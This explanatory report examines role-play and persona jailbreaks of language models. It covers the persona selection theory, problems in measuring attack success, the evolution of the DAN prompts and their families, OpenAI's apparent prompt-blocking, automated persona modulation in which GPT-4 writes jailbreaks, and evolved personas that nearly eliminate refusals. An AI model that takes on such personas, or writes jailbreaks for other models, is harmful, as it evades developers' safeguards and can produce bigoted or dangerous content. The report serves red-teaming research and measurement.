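# Role-play and persona prompts as a cheap way to call up harmful characters in language models

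## Characters in a language model and what it costs to call one up

A role-play prompt gives a language model a part to play, or places a request inside a fictional or professional scene. People use such prompts to rehearse job interviews or to write dialogue for games. Some role-play prompts also bring out a character that ignores the rules the developer trained into the model, and the model then answers requests it would normally refuse. Any prompt with that effect is called a jailbreak. Role-play jailbreaks take little effort because they require no access to a model's inner workings and often no technical knowledge. The ease of bringing out a harmful character this way raises the question of whether safety training removed it from the model or only made it unlikely to appear.

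### One model, many speakers

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they adjust it to predict the text in an enormous collection of human writing, such as novels, screenplays, interviews, news and forum arguments.

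To predict text well, a model has to infer who is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with a made-up encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unlabeled author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. At the fifth token of a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas argued that real language models do something similar but rougher, forming partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions that shape the text that follows.

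The pseudonymous writer janus made the point more generally in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which distinguishes the simulator (the trained model) from the characters it simulates. janus argued that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the model's own limit. Nothing in the objective favors decent characters. For example, a model has to simulate a plausible criminal to predict a crime novel well.

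*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a character, usually called a "persona" in the literature, as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends is still one character if their values stay the same.

Post-training, the second phase of training, makes the Assistant the model's default character, the one that users of a commercial chatbot normally meet. Even before post-training, a model can pass for a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue and lets the model fill in the assistant's lines. Post-training adjusts the model on many such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of the replies to train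 the model.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, named this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim that a model learns to simulate a wide range of characters during pretraining, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

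*The persona selection model* states its account formally in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible characters. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant, adding weight to hypotheses that predicted the desired reply and reducing the weight of those that predicted something else. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further. The post explains many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain a long run of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, which is overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. A role-play prompt fits the same account because it is also evidence about who is speaking.

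Marks and colleagues don't present the idea as new, and they credit Andreas, janus, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, the 2023 paper, compares a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and just gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. If you ask for the reveal twice, you may get two different objects. Similarly, a model keeps many possible characters in play and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds. Shanahan and colleagues also say a jailbreak shows that the pretrained model can support nasty characters. They don't think the model has a hidden true self with plans of its own for a jailbreak to expose.

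The theory's proponents say they are unsure how much of a model's behavior it explains. They describe a range of views, from an "operating system" that runs characters neutrally and has no goals of its own, to a "masked shoggoth", an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a disguise. Some of their evidence suggests continuity with pretraining. For instance, researchers have found that an "Assistant axis" in a model's internal activity exists before post-training. Other evidence fits the theory less well. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's side of a dialogue in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a task involving mass poisoning. The model gave the outcome that led to the dice problem an 88% probability and the other 1%. Over many variants of the test, the pretrained version typically stayed near even odds, so post-training had evidently changed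 more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues also think it plausible that the theory will become less useful as developers scale up post-training.

### Demoted or removed

If post-training only reweights the characters, a harmful one becomes improbable, but a prompt that supplies enough evidence for it can bring it back. This report calls such a character demoted. A removed character is one the model can no longer produce, whatever the prompt.

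If a character has only been made less likely, more context pointing toward it or more attempts should raise the chance of seeing it, and a developer who blocks one prompt should expect others to work. A theorem about prompt length makes part of this precise. If the character has been removed, extra context and attempts won't bring it out. One success is enough to prove that the character was still there, but no number of failures can prove that it was removed, because an untried prompt might still work. The best available evidence for removal is a more thorough search that still fails.

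It can be hard to tell whether a model has lost the ability to produce harmful text or is only blocked from producing it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that claimed to explain how to make a biological weapon, with no dialogue around it and no Assistant to refuse. The model changed the subject every time. It may have lost the ability to continue such a text. Post-training may equally have added something like a content filter, which screens every character's output but leaves the characters themselves intact. Both explanations predict the same outputs until someone gets past the filter.

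Post-training seems to reduce a model's range somewhat. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared models from several families on nine collections of text and found that those trained with RLHF predicted ordinary writing worse than the pretrained models they came from. Further training on prediction did not fully close the gap. It is therefore too strong to say that post-training only reweights what a model learned and loses none of it. But we can't tell from a general loss of accuracy which voices the model has become worse at producing, and a model may need less accuracy to play a villain than to predict internet text well.

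Minder and colleagues suspect that values added only after pretraining can be superficial, so they inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models that saw the reflections from the start of pretraining made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. But models that saw them only near the end were at least as resistant to jailbreaks, so jailbreak resistance is a poor guide to how deep a model's values go. Minder and colleagues describe even this method as placing the desired character among many others.

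### Five units of cost

Elicitation cost is what it takes to bring a character out. Researchers measure it in at least five ways: prompt length, number of attempts, time, money and skill. These measures can rank models differently. Suppose a twelve-word prompt brings out a harmful character in one model, but only about once in 400 tries, while a second model needs a 3,000-word scene that works every time. The first model is far easier to break in terms of prompt length, but the second is easier in terms of attempts.

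Finding a prompt may take a specialist several days, but once the specialist posts it online, the next user needs only to copy and paste it. Studies of expert testers measure the specialist's effort. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most requests in a domain. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

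### What an attack success rate measures

The most common measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield the harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. The rate depends a good deal on the experimenter's choices as well as on the model under test.

One choice is how many tries each question gets, since many studies count a question as a success if any try works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point to a study that tested its own method with 392 tries per question and a rival method with one. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 questions without any jailbreak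 to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 tries each and the randomness of the output turned up, 83% of the questions counted as successes. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

Some of the questions are also so mild that answering them doesn't show a model has taken on a harmful character. All 160 were written for that earlier study to break the rules of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded on the first plain request. But one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were harmless.

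The method used to judge replies can distort results just as much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, list the tests used in well-known studies. Some look for refusal phrases, some check whether the reply responds to the request, and others compare it with a company's safety policy. Their own stricter standard requires the model to identify the malicious intent and give a complete answer. They applied it to 330 replies to jailbreak prompts, all from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and all free of stock refusals such as "I'm sorry". A judge that looks for refusal phrases would have passed nearly all of them, but human labelers accepted only 73, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Mu ran six automated judges on the same replies. Only 65% of the replies marked as successes by the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, were marked correctly.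 The most accurate of the six, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately, wrongly passed just 3.9% of the failures.

A fairly accurate judge can still make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each model succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but its errors raise one model's measured success rate and lower the other's. On the first model, it counts 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures as successes, which gives 46%.

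### Playing a villain and helping one

Judges also have trouble separating a reply's tone from the help it gives, which they must do when they score role-play. A model can play a threatening, contemptuous villain without giving any usable help, or give dangerous instructions in a neutral tone. Mu makes the same point about judges that look for toxic language, since toxicity doesn't show whether a reply fulfills the request. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so a model playing a villain may comply with a harmful request but give little useful help.

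*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leading models portray characters of differing morality. The models played 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Other language models scored the performances, starting from 5 and deducting points whenever a model slipped out of character. Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good people 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop therefore came when characters became selfish, and outright malice lowered the score only a little further. The models also often played scheming characters as bullies.

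Those scores may mean that safety training has made models worse at portraying harmful characters, but they don't show whether the characters are less dangerous. Yi and colleagues measured fidelity to a role, and nobody in the experiment tried to extract dangerous information. A model could fail their test by playing a poisoner unconvincingly and still give the correct dose.

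## "Do anything now" prompts in 2023

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that got the chatbot to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now". The student, who gave only the name Walker, had seen other Reddit users make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl", according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Walker asked ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, a second AI that didn't have to follow ChatGPT's rules. ChatGPT then commented on Hitler and named a culprit in the Kennedy assassination, which it would normally have declined to do. Walker wanted to show that the restrictions weren't very strict, not to turn the chatbot evil.

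Within days the prompt stopped working for some users. They suspected that OpenAI was intervening, so they reworded the text until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dates DAN 5.0 to February 4, 2023. That version added a game in which the character lost points for each refusal and would cease to exist at zero. DAN 6.0 and a variant called "Simple DAN" appeared three days later. OpenAI declined to comment, but its chief technology officer had told The Washington Post in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week.

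In some of the failed attempts, ChatGPT took on the role of DAN but still refused the requests. Vice's reporters asked DAN for the worst word it knew and for a government secret, and the chatbot refused both "even as DAN". If a character is a set of traits and values, this was still the Assistant under a different name.

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared four versions of the prompt that spring. They put 40 questions through each version five times and judged the replies by hand. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. These totals understate the gap, because ten of the questions were about political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered every time with or without a jailbreak. Without those questions, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts and DAN 7.0 in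 146. Liu and colleagues think the older text did worse because OpenAI had started to ban it, which fits what the Reddit users reported. But the later versions may also have been better written, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Families of prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, the largest study of these texts, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two open datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Three people labeled a sample of 400 and agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't show how often they agreed with the tags. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) considered the labels inaccurate and redid them by hand for their own dataset. The 1,405 prompts are best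 understood as texts that people shared as jailbreaks, whether or not they worked.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by how many edits it takes to turn one into another. They found 131 groups, most of them tiny, and concentrated on the 11 largest. The earliest of these, "Basic", consists of DAN and its close copies. It relies mainly on the second character, along with many reminders that the rules don't apply to that character.

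Later families of prompts added other techniques. In "Advanced" prompts, the user claims to have switched on a special developer mode, says the mode is too new to be in the model's training data, and tells the model to make up an answer when it has no real one. "Opposite" prompts call for two replies, one from ChatGPT and one from a character who contradicts it. "Virtualization" prompts set the instructions in a fictional world. "Toxic" prompts require swearing in every sentence. In "Exception" prompts, the user claims that the usual ethical rules don't apply to the conversation.

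Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, sorted 448 prompts by strategy instead of wording. They separate prompts that ask the model to play a person or act out a scene from prompts that ask it to simulate another AI, such as a version of itself with more privileges or a made-up model. DAN is a made-up model. Walker's prompt therefore needed ChatGPT to play an assistant with the rules taken out, which is much closer to its default character than a villain from a novel is.

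Nearly everyone who wrote jailbreaks in early 2023 used pretense. Liu and colleagues found it in 76 of the 78 prompts they took from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They point out that pretense only requires changing the setting of the conversation, while hiding a request in a translation task, for example, requires knowing two languages. Pretense also worked better than most of the alternatives. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested many attacks on GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. A persona text describing an amoral chatbot and a developer-mode text each succeeded 97% of the time, the best result among the fixed attacks. Encoding the request in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, succeeded 3% of the time and mostly produced unclear replies.

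Jailbreaking took little skill or money. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once. Only 28 shared them over more than 100 days, and the most prolific of these posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers. When Yu and colleagues asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks, even inexperienced participants could produce ones that worked. Liu and colleagues paid $402.21 for 31,200 queries to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or about 1.3 cents each.

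### Longer prompts, but not clearly better ones

Jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection average 555 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, which is 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts shared on the same platforms. The Basic family averages 426 tokens and the Advanced family 934. Jailbreak prompts also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in each of those months, and it looks as if each update forced people to write longer prompts.

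Longer prompts did not clearly work better. Shen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.156 between a prompt's length and its success rate, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the longer prompt always does better. The p-value was 0.257, so a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if length made no difference.

Both findings can hold because people wrote longer prompts in response to a changing ChatGPT, while the correlation comes from testing 55 of those prompts on a single version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had frozen in March. Someone who added 300 tokens in September to get past ChatGPT's defenses at the time would gain nothing from them against a model that never had those defenses. There was also little room for improvement, since 37 of the 55 prompts already succeeded more than 80% of the time.

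Selection probably matters too. People share prompts that work and forget the others, so the short prompts in the collection are likely to be more effective than most short prompts. Some of the extra length has nothing to do with getting past a refusal. For example, a prompt writer who wants a character to swear and format its replies in a particular way has to include instructions for both.

Neither finding is strong. The peaks come from monthly averages over a single year, and the mix of prompts changed during that year. From September on, most jailbreaks came from websites such as FlowGPT, where two new families of longer-than-average role-play prompts were spreading. Part of the growth may therefore reflect a change in what people wanted from the model. The correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so 55 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from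 length.

### What the success rates count

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They picked 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each and checked the questions by hand. They asked each question five times with every prompt, which gave 107,250 samples for each model. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the small open models ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna.

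ChatGLM also served as the judge. Given 15 labeled examples, it labeled each reply as answering the question or not. It matched human labels on about 90% of a 400-reply sample, but its reported precision and recall imply that it counted roughly one in seven non-answers as answers.

On GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. However, the model also answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, including 78% of the legal questions, 80% of the financial ones and 97% of those on political lobbying. The policy prohibited many things that GPT-3.5 seldom refused to do. For example, one question asks how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax, and another asks how to divide savings between retirement accounts. Both fell under the policy's ban on tailored legal and financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed.

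The average therefore combines two very different results. In six of the 13 scenarios, GPT-3.5 answered most of the plain questions, and adding the wrapper (the role-play text around an unchanged question) raised the average success rate only from 74% to 77%. In the other seven, the wrapper raised it from 12% to 61%.

Wrappers even lowered the success rate on political lobbying, from 97% to 90%. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked directly but refused when an "Exception" prompt had cast it in a sexual role, because the emails were outside that character's purpose. The refusal is decent evidence that the wrapper had changed who was speaking, since the Assistant had done the same task.

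The effect of the wrappers was clearer for questions about illegal activity than in the overall average. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of these questions without a wrapper and 51.7% with one, and the best prompt got an answer every time. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.3% to 54.4%. Databricks had trained Dolly to follow instructions but had not used RLHF, and Dolly answered 77% of the questions with or without a wrapper. The wrappers made a difference only where a model had learned to refuse, as we'd expect if they were undoing some of the effect of post-training.

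### Three versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI offered developers dated versions of its models, called snapshots. Shen and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts on the GPT-3.5 snapshots from March, June and November 2023. They also tested 129 prompts from outside the 11 large families.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
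|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions inside the most popular persona text on JailbreakChat, the same one that reached 97% in *Jailbroken*, and labeled the replies by hand. GPT-3.5 answered all 100 questions in March and 96 in June. GPT-4 answered 78 in March but only 31 in June. Without the persona text, the number it answered also fell, from 21 to 5, so GPT-4 had evidently become more cautious in general.

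Other tests found that jailbreak prompts had become less effective against GPT-3.5 by June. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) reports that most human-written templates became much less successful between the two snapshots and only nine became more successful, though both versions could still be jailbroken on each of 100 questions. These studies used different prompts and questions, so the June update may have weakened some prompts but not others. Shen and colleagues' average would also understate a drop, because the model answered so many of their questions even without a jailbreak prompt.

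In the November result, the average success rate for the large families fell to 10.3%. About 71% of those prompts worked less than a tenth of the time, including the ones that had done best on earlier snapshots. Some of the remaining successes may be errors by the judge.

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, ran prompts from the same collection on the same three snapshots and found a smaller decline, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The difference is largely because Takemoto tried 24 prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. If every try had an independent 10.3% chance, 24 tries would succeed on 93% of the questions. The November figure was much lower because the successes were concentrated on the same mild questions. That month, the prompts got answers to all 30 questions asking for legal opinions but to only three of the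 30 about illegal activity. Without a jailbreak, none of the illegal-activity questions got an answer in 25 tries each.

### Recognizing the text

After the November drop, GPT-3.5 answered 10% of questions inside the wrapper, compared with roughly 42% outside it. Adding one of these texts now made an answer much less likely, even for questions the model normally answered. Better safety training is the obvious explanation for the drop, but it doesn't fit this pattern well. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 so that any character it played kept the Assistant's values, the wrapper would have had no effect, and the two rates would have been about the same.

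Shen and colleagues checked this by putting harmless requests, such as adding one and one, inside prompts that no longer worked. The November snapshot refused those too. A character with good values would have no reason to refuse such a request, so the refusals seem to have depended on the text around it. In February, by contrast, ChatGPT had played DAN and turned down particular requests. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. It could have been a separate filter, or OpenAI could have trained the model to refuse when it saw texts like these. The test result fits either explanation.

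Light rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 39%, and the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to as much as 86%. The average only returned to about the rate for plain questions, so for many prompts rewording may only have stopped the automatic refusal. The best prompt far exceeded that rate, which suggests that its character still worked once the new wording avoided that refusal.

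Results for the smaller families also suggest that the safeguard worked from texts OpenAI had already seen. Their prompts were slightly less effective than the famous ones in March but more effective in November. Members of one Discord group had asked others not to post its "Anarchy" prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Recognizing jailbreak prompts by their wording would also have been practical. Shen and colleagues found that most of them are close in meaning to ordinary requests for ChatGPT to play a virtual character, so a filter based on meaning would have risked blocking a lot of innocent role-play. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on a month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Real traffic might have been harder to classify, since they built part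 of their data by sampling prompts from JailbreakChat in proportion to users' votes, which keeps popular older prompts in the data.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. All but one of the attacks on GPT-3.5 became less effective over time, which the paper attributes to better safety alignment. A decline across so many methods suggests that OpenAI did more than block a few famous prompts. But the exception, PAIR, is consistent with prompt blocking. It uses a second model to write a prompt for each question and revise it until it works, so there is no standard text for a safeguard to learn. Both explanations may be right, since OpenAI could have improved the model's general caution and blocked known prompts in the same update.

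Whatever the safeguard was, GPT-3.5 could still play a character that answered harmful questions. Three unaltered prompts from the smaller families succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November snapshot. Even if they got an answer to every question in the six lenient scenarios, they would have needed to succeed on about 63% of the rest to score that high, and the rest covered topics like malware, fraud and physical harm. OpenAI had made the character harder to call up with well-known prompts.

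## Harmful personas written by another model

People used a "do anything now" (DAN) prompt by pasting the same text before every question, which gave OpenAI a text to recognize. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., 2023) describes a method that needs no standard text, because a language model writes new characters for each question. The underlying technique, which the paper calls persona modulation, steers a model into a specific personality that is likely to comply with a given harmful request. Unlike someone writing a DAN prompt, the attacker starts from the question and works out what kind of character would willingly answer it.

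### Four steps, most of them automated

Shah and colleagues divide the attack into four steps. The attacker picks a category of harm, such as disinformation campaigns, and then a question in that category. Next, the attacker thinks of a persona who would give a harmful answer, such as a propagandist, and writes a prompt that gets the model to adopt that persona. Writing this prompt by hand takes a lot of time, because leading models generally declined to take on a harmful persona when simply told to. The choice of persona also strongly affected whether the attack worked.

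To automate the process, Shah and colleagues wrote a single prompt that made GPT-4 act as a research assistant who produces jailbreaks. Given a category, GPT-4 wrote the questions, invented the personas and composed the prompts. GPT-3.5 generally failed to write prompts that worked, so the method needed a fairly capable model.

The research assistant was itself a character that OpenAI's training should have kept GPT-4 from playing. GPT-4 was still somewhat cautious in the role and avoided very explicit questions. For the genocide category, for example, it wrote a question about population control.

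For each of 43 categories of content that AI companies prohibit, GPT-4 wrote one question, five personas and three prompts per persona, which made 645 prompts in all. Shah and colleagues ran every prompt three times on each of three models: GPT-4 itself, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B, an open model trained on data from GPT-3.5. Each model therefore gave 45 replies per category, or 1,935 in total. For comparison, they also asked each question 20 times without a persona.

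They counted every reply instead of keeping the best of several tries, and they did not revise prompts that failed. Their success rates are therefore close to the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and lower than many in this literature.

### Harmful replies before and after

With a persona, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna. (One passage in the paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the abstract and results table both give these figures.) Shah and colleagues describe GPT-4's change as a 185-fold increase, but its starting rate of 0.23% is only two of 860 replies. A third harmful reply without a persona would have cut the ratio to about 122.

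GPT-4 was also used to classify whether each reply contained harmful content related to the category. Shah and colleagues checked its accuracy by labeling 300 replies themselves. Of the replies it marked as harmful, 91% were, but it missed about a third of the harmful replies, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. If its errors on those 300 replies were typical, GPT-4's true rate of harmful replies would be nearer 59%.

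Of the three models, Claude 2 gave harmful replies to persona prompts most often, and Vicuna, the smallest, did so least often. This order is surprising because an earlier attack by Zou and colleagues, which used strings of text optimized on Vicuna models, had succeeded only 2.1% of the time on Claude 2, compared with 46.9% on GPT-4. Playing a persona takes some ability, so a weaker model may be worse at it, though nobody tested this explanation. The comparison is also imperfect because the models didn't all receive the persona in the same way. GPT-4 and Vicuna received it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Claude 2 had no system prompt, so it received the persona in the user's message.

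Persona prompts from the same project still worked on later open models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a sample of 1,100 of them on three models, which gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions without a persona prompt.

### Attitudes more than instructions

The rates varied enormously from one category to another. These are some of the highest and lowest, with a few from the middle:

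| Category | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna-33B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting xenophobia | 97.78% | 100.00% | 91.11% | 96.30% |
| Supporting child labor | 91.11% | 95.56% | 71.11% | 85.93% |
| Encouraging copyright violation | 93.33% | 91.11% | 68.89% | 84.44% |
| Promoting disinformation campaigns | 77.78% | 86.67% | 84.44% | 82.96% |
| Promoting sexism | 82.22% | 100.00% | 60.00% | 80.74% |
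| Supporting insider trading | 57.78% | 71.11% | 84.44% | 71.11% |
| Supporting terrorist activities | 8.89% | 73.33% | 8.89% | 30.37% |
| Encouraging illegal hacking | 13.33% | 48.89% | 6.67% | 22.96% |
| Spreading computer malware | 13.33% | 8.89% | 8.89% | 10.37% |
| Encouraging theft | 0.00% | 8.89% | 0.00% | 2.96% |

Most of the highest-scoring categories involve an attitude, such as contempt for foreigners or women. Several near the bottom involve a specific crime, including theft, malware, extortion and doxing (publishing someone's private details). The pattern is loose, since copyright violation and insider trading also scored high. Each category had only one question, so a different question about theft, for example, might have scored much higher.

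The questions were also mild. For sexism, GPT-4 wrote a request to describe the roles of men and women in society. For human trafficking, it asked about the process of moving people across borders. An ordinary chatbot would answer both harmlessly, so the low rates without a persona don't show that the models were refusing. In many cases, the persona must have changed how the models answered questions they were already willing to answer.

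The experiment is fairly good evidence of a change of character, because the question stayed the same and a bigoted reply replaced an even-handed one. A character is partly a set of values, and the values in the text had changed. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that a model will give dangerous help. A xenophobic rant requires no knowledge that the Assistant withholds, and the judge counted a rant the same as a working recipe. Shah said in Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots* that the attacks mainly show people can get models to say things their developers don't want them to say.

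It is open to dispute whether the model even changes character. In a comment on a summary that the team posted on the AI Alignment Forum, RogerDearnaley described the method as asking what an unreasonable person would say about a bad thing, and trying variants until the model answers. On this view, the model writes a bigot's lines as a novelist would, with no change in its own values. A single reply isn't enough to tell whether those values have changed, because a bigot and a novelist imitating one could write the same paragraph.

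Some of the replies that Shah and colleagues present as successes contain traces of a voice other than the persona's. In one, GPT-4 lists several manipulative tactics and then warns that they are highly unethical. In another, Vicuna narrates an act of cruelty to a cat and condemns it in the same sentence. We wouldn't expect either remark if the persona had fully replaced the Assistant.

A long conversation would be a better test, since a character's values should persist when the subject changes. Shah and colleagues say that persona modulation puts the model in a lasting chat mode in which it will collaborate on multi-step tasks, but they scored only the first reply to each question.

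The paper's most alarming examples, such as instructions for making methamphetamine or a bomb, came from a version of the attack in which a person edited GPT-4's work and kept talking to the model afterward. Shah and colleagues chose these examples to show what was possible. They did not measure how often they could get them, so the 42.48% is not the rate at which GPT-4 explained how to build a bomb.

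Their claim to have broken 42 of the 43 categories on at least one model also needs care, because they counted a category as broken if the judge flagged even one reply out of 45. GPT-4 met that standard with one flagged reply for genocide and one for harassment.

### What automation saved

Generating the 45 replies for one category took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3, or at most 7 cents per reply. In an average category, about 19 of GPT-4's 45 replies counted as harmful, so each harmful reply cost at most 16 cents. In the forum summary, which shares the paper's title, Pour, rusheb and colleagues (2023) put the cost of writing 15 attack prompts at less than $2.

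Shah and colleagues estimate that a successful attack takes one to four hours by hand, 10 to 30 minutes when a person edits the model's drafts, and seconds when fully automated. These estimates come from their own experience, and they did not time independent testers. Human help improved the results. GPT-4 sometimes invented a persona that didn't suit the question, and a person could fix it. A person could also continue the conversation after a disappointing first reply. They report that with this help the attack drew harmful replies to almost all of the questions.

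These figures exclude the work of writing the prompt that turned GPT-4 into a research assistant. Pour and colleagues credit Feuillade-Montixi with developing the prompting techniques behind it, and neither text estimates how long that took. Automation still required skill, but one specialist's prompt could replace hundreds of hand-written ones, so each attack took a small sum of money instead of hours of skilled labor. The team warned the affected companies before publishing and withheld the prompt, so anyone without it had to write their own.

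A company that obtained the prompt could try to block it, but blocking the 645 persona prompts would achieve little because GPT-4 could write more. A company would also struggle to train a model not to play characters. Pour told Scientific American that taking on personas is central to what these models do, and Shah thought that reducing harmful personas to zero was probably unrealistic.

### A persona that ends refusals but not caution

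Shah and colleagues matched each persona to its question, so their results don't show how a persona unrelated to the request affects the model. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for general-purpose personas that would make a model less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

Zhang and colleagues started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the names and backstories. They improved the descriptions with a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. In each round, a language model blended five random pairs of descriptions and rewrote, lengthened or shortened five others. The researchers tested the ten new descriptions on 200 harmful requests, measured how often the target model refused, and kept the 35 descriptions, old or new, that led to the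 fewest refusals. Forty rounds took 4.5 hours.

On GPT-4o mini, the search had a head start. The best of the 35 original characters, with no evolution at all, already cut refusals to 47.5% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On the larger GPT-4o, the best original character only brought them down to 93.7%. The evolved personas nearly eliminated refusals on both models, both on AdvBench and on harmful requests from a second test suite, TrustLLM:

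| Model and requests | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, with persona | Harmful answers, no persona | Harmful answers, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |

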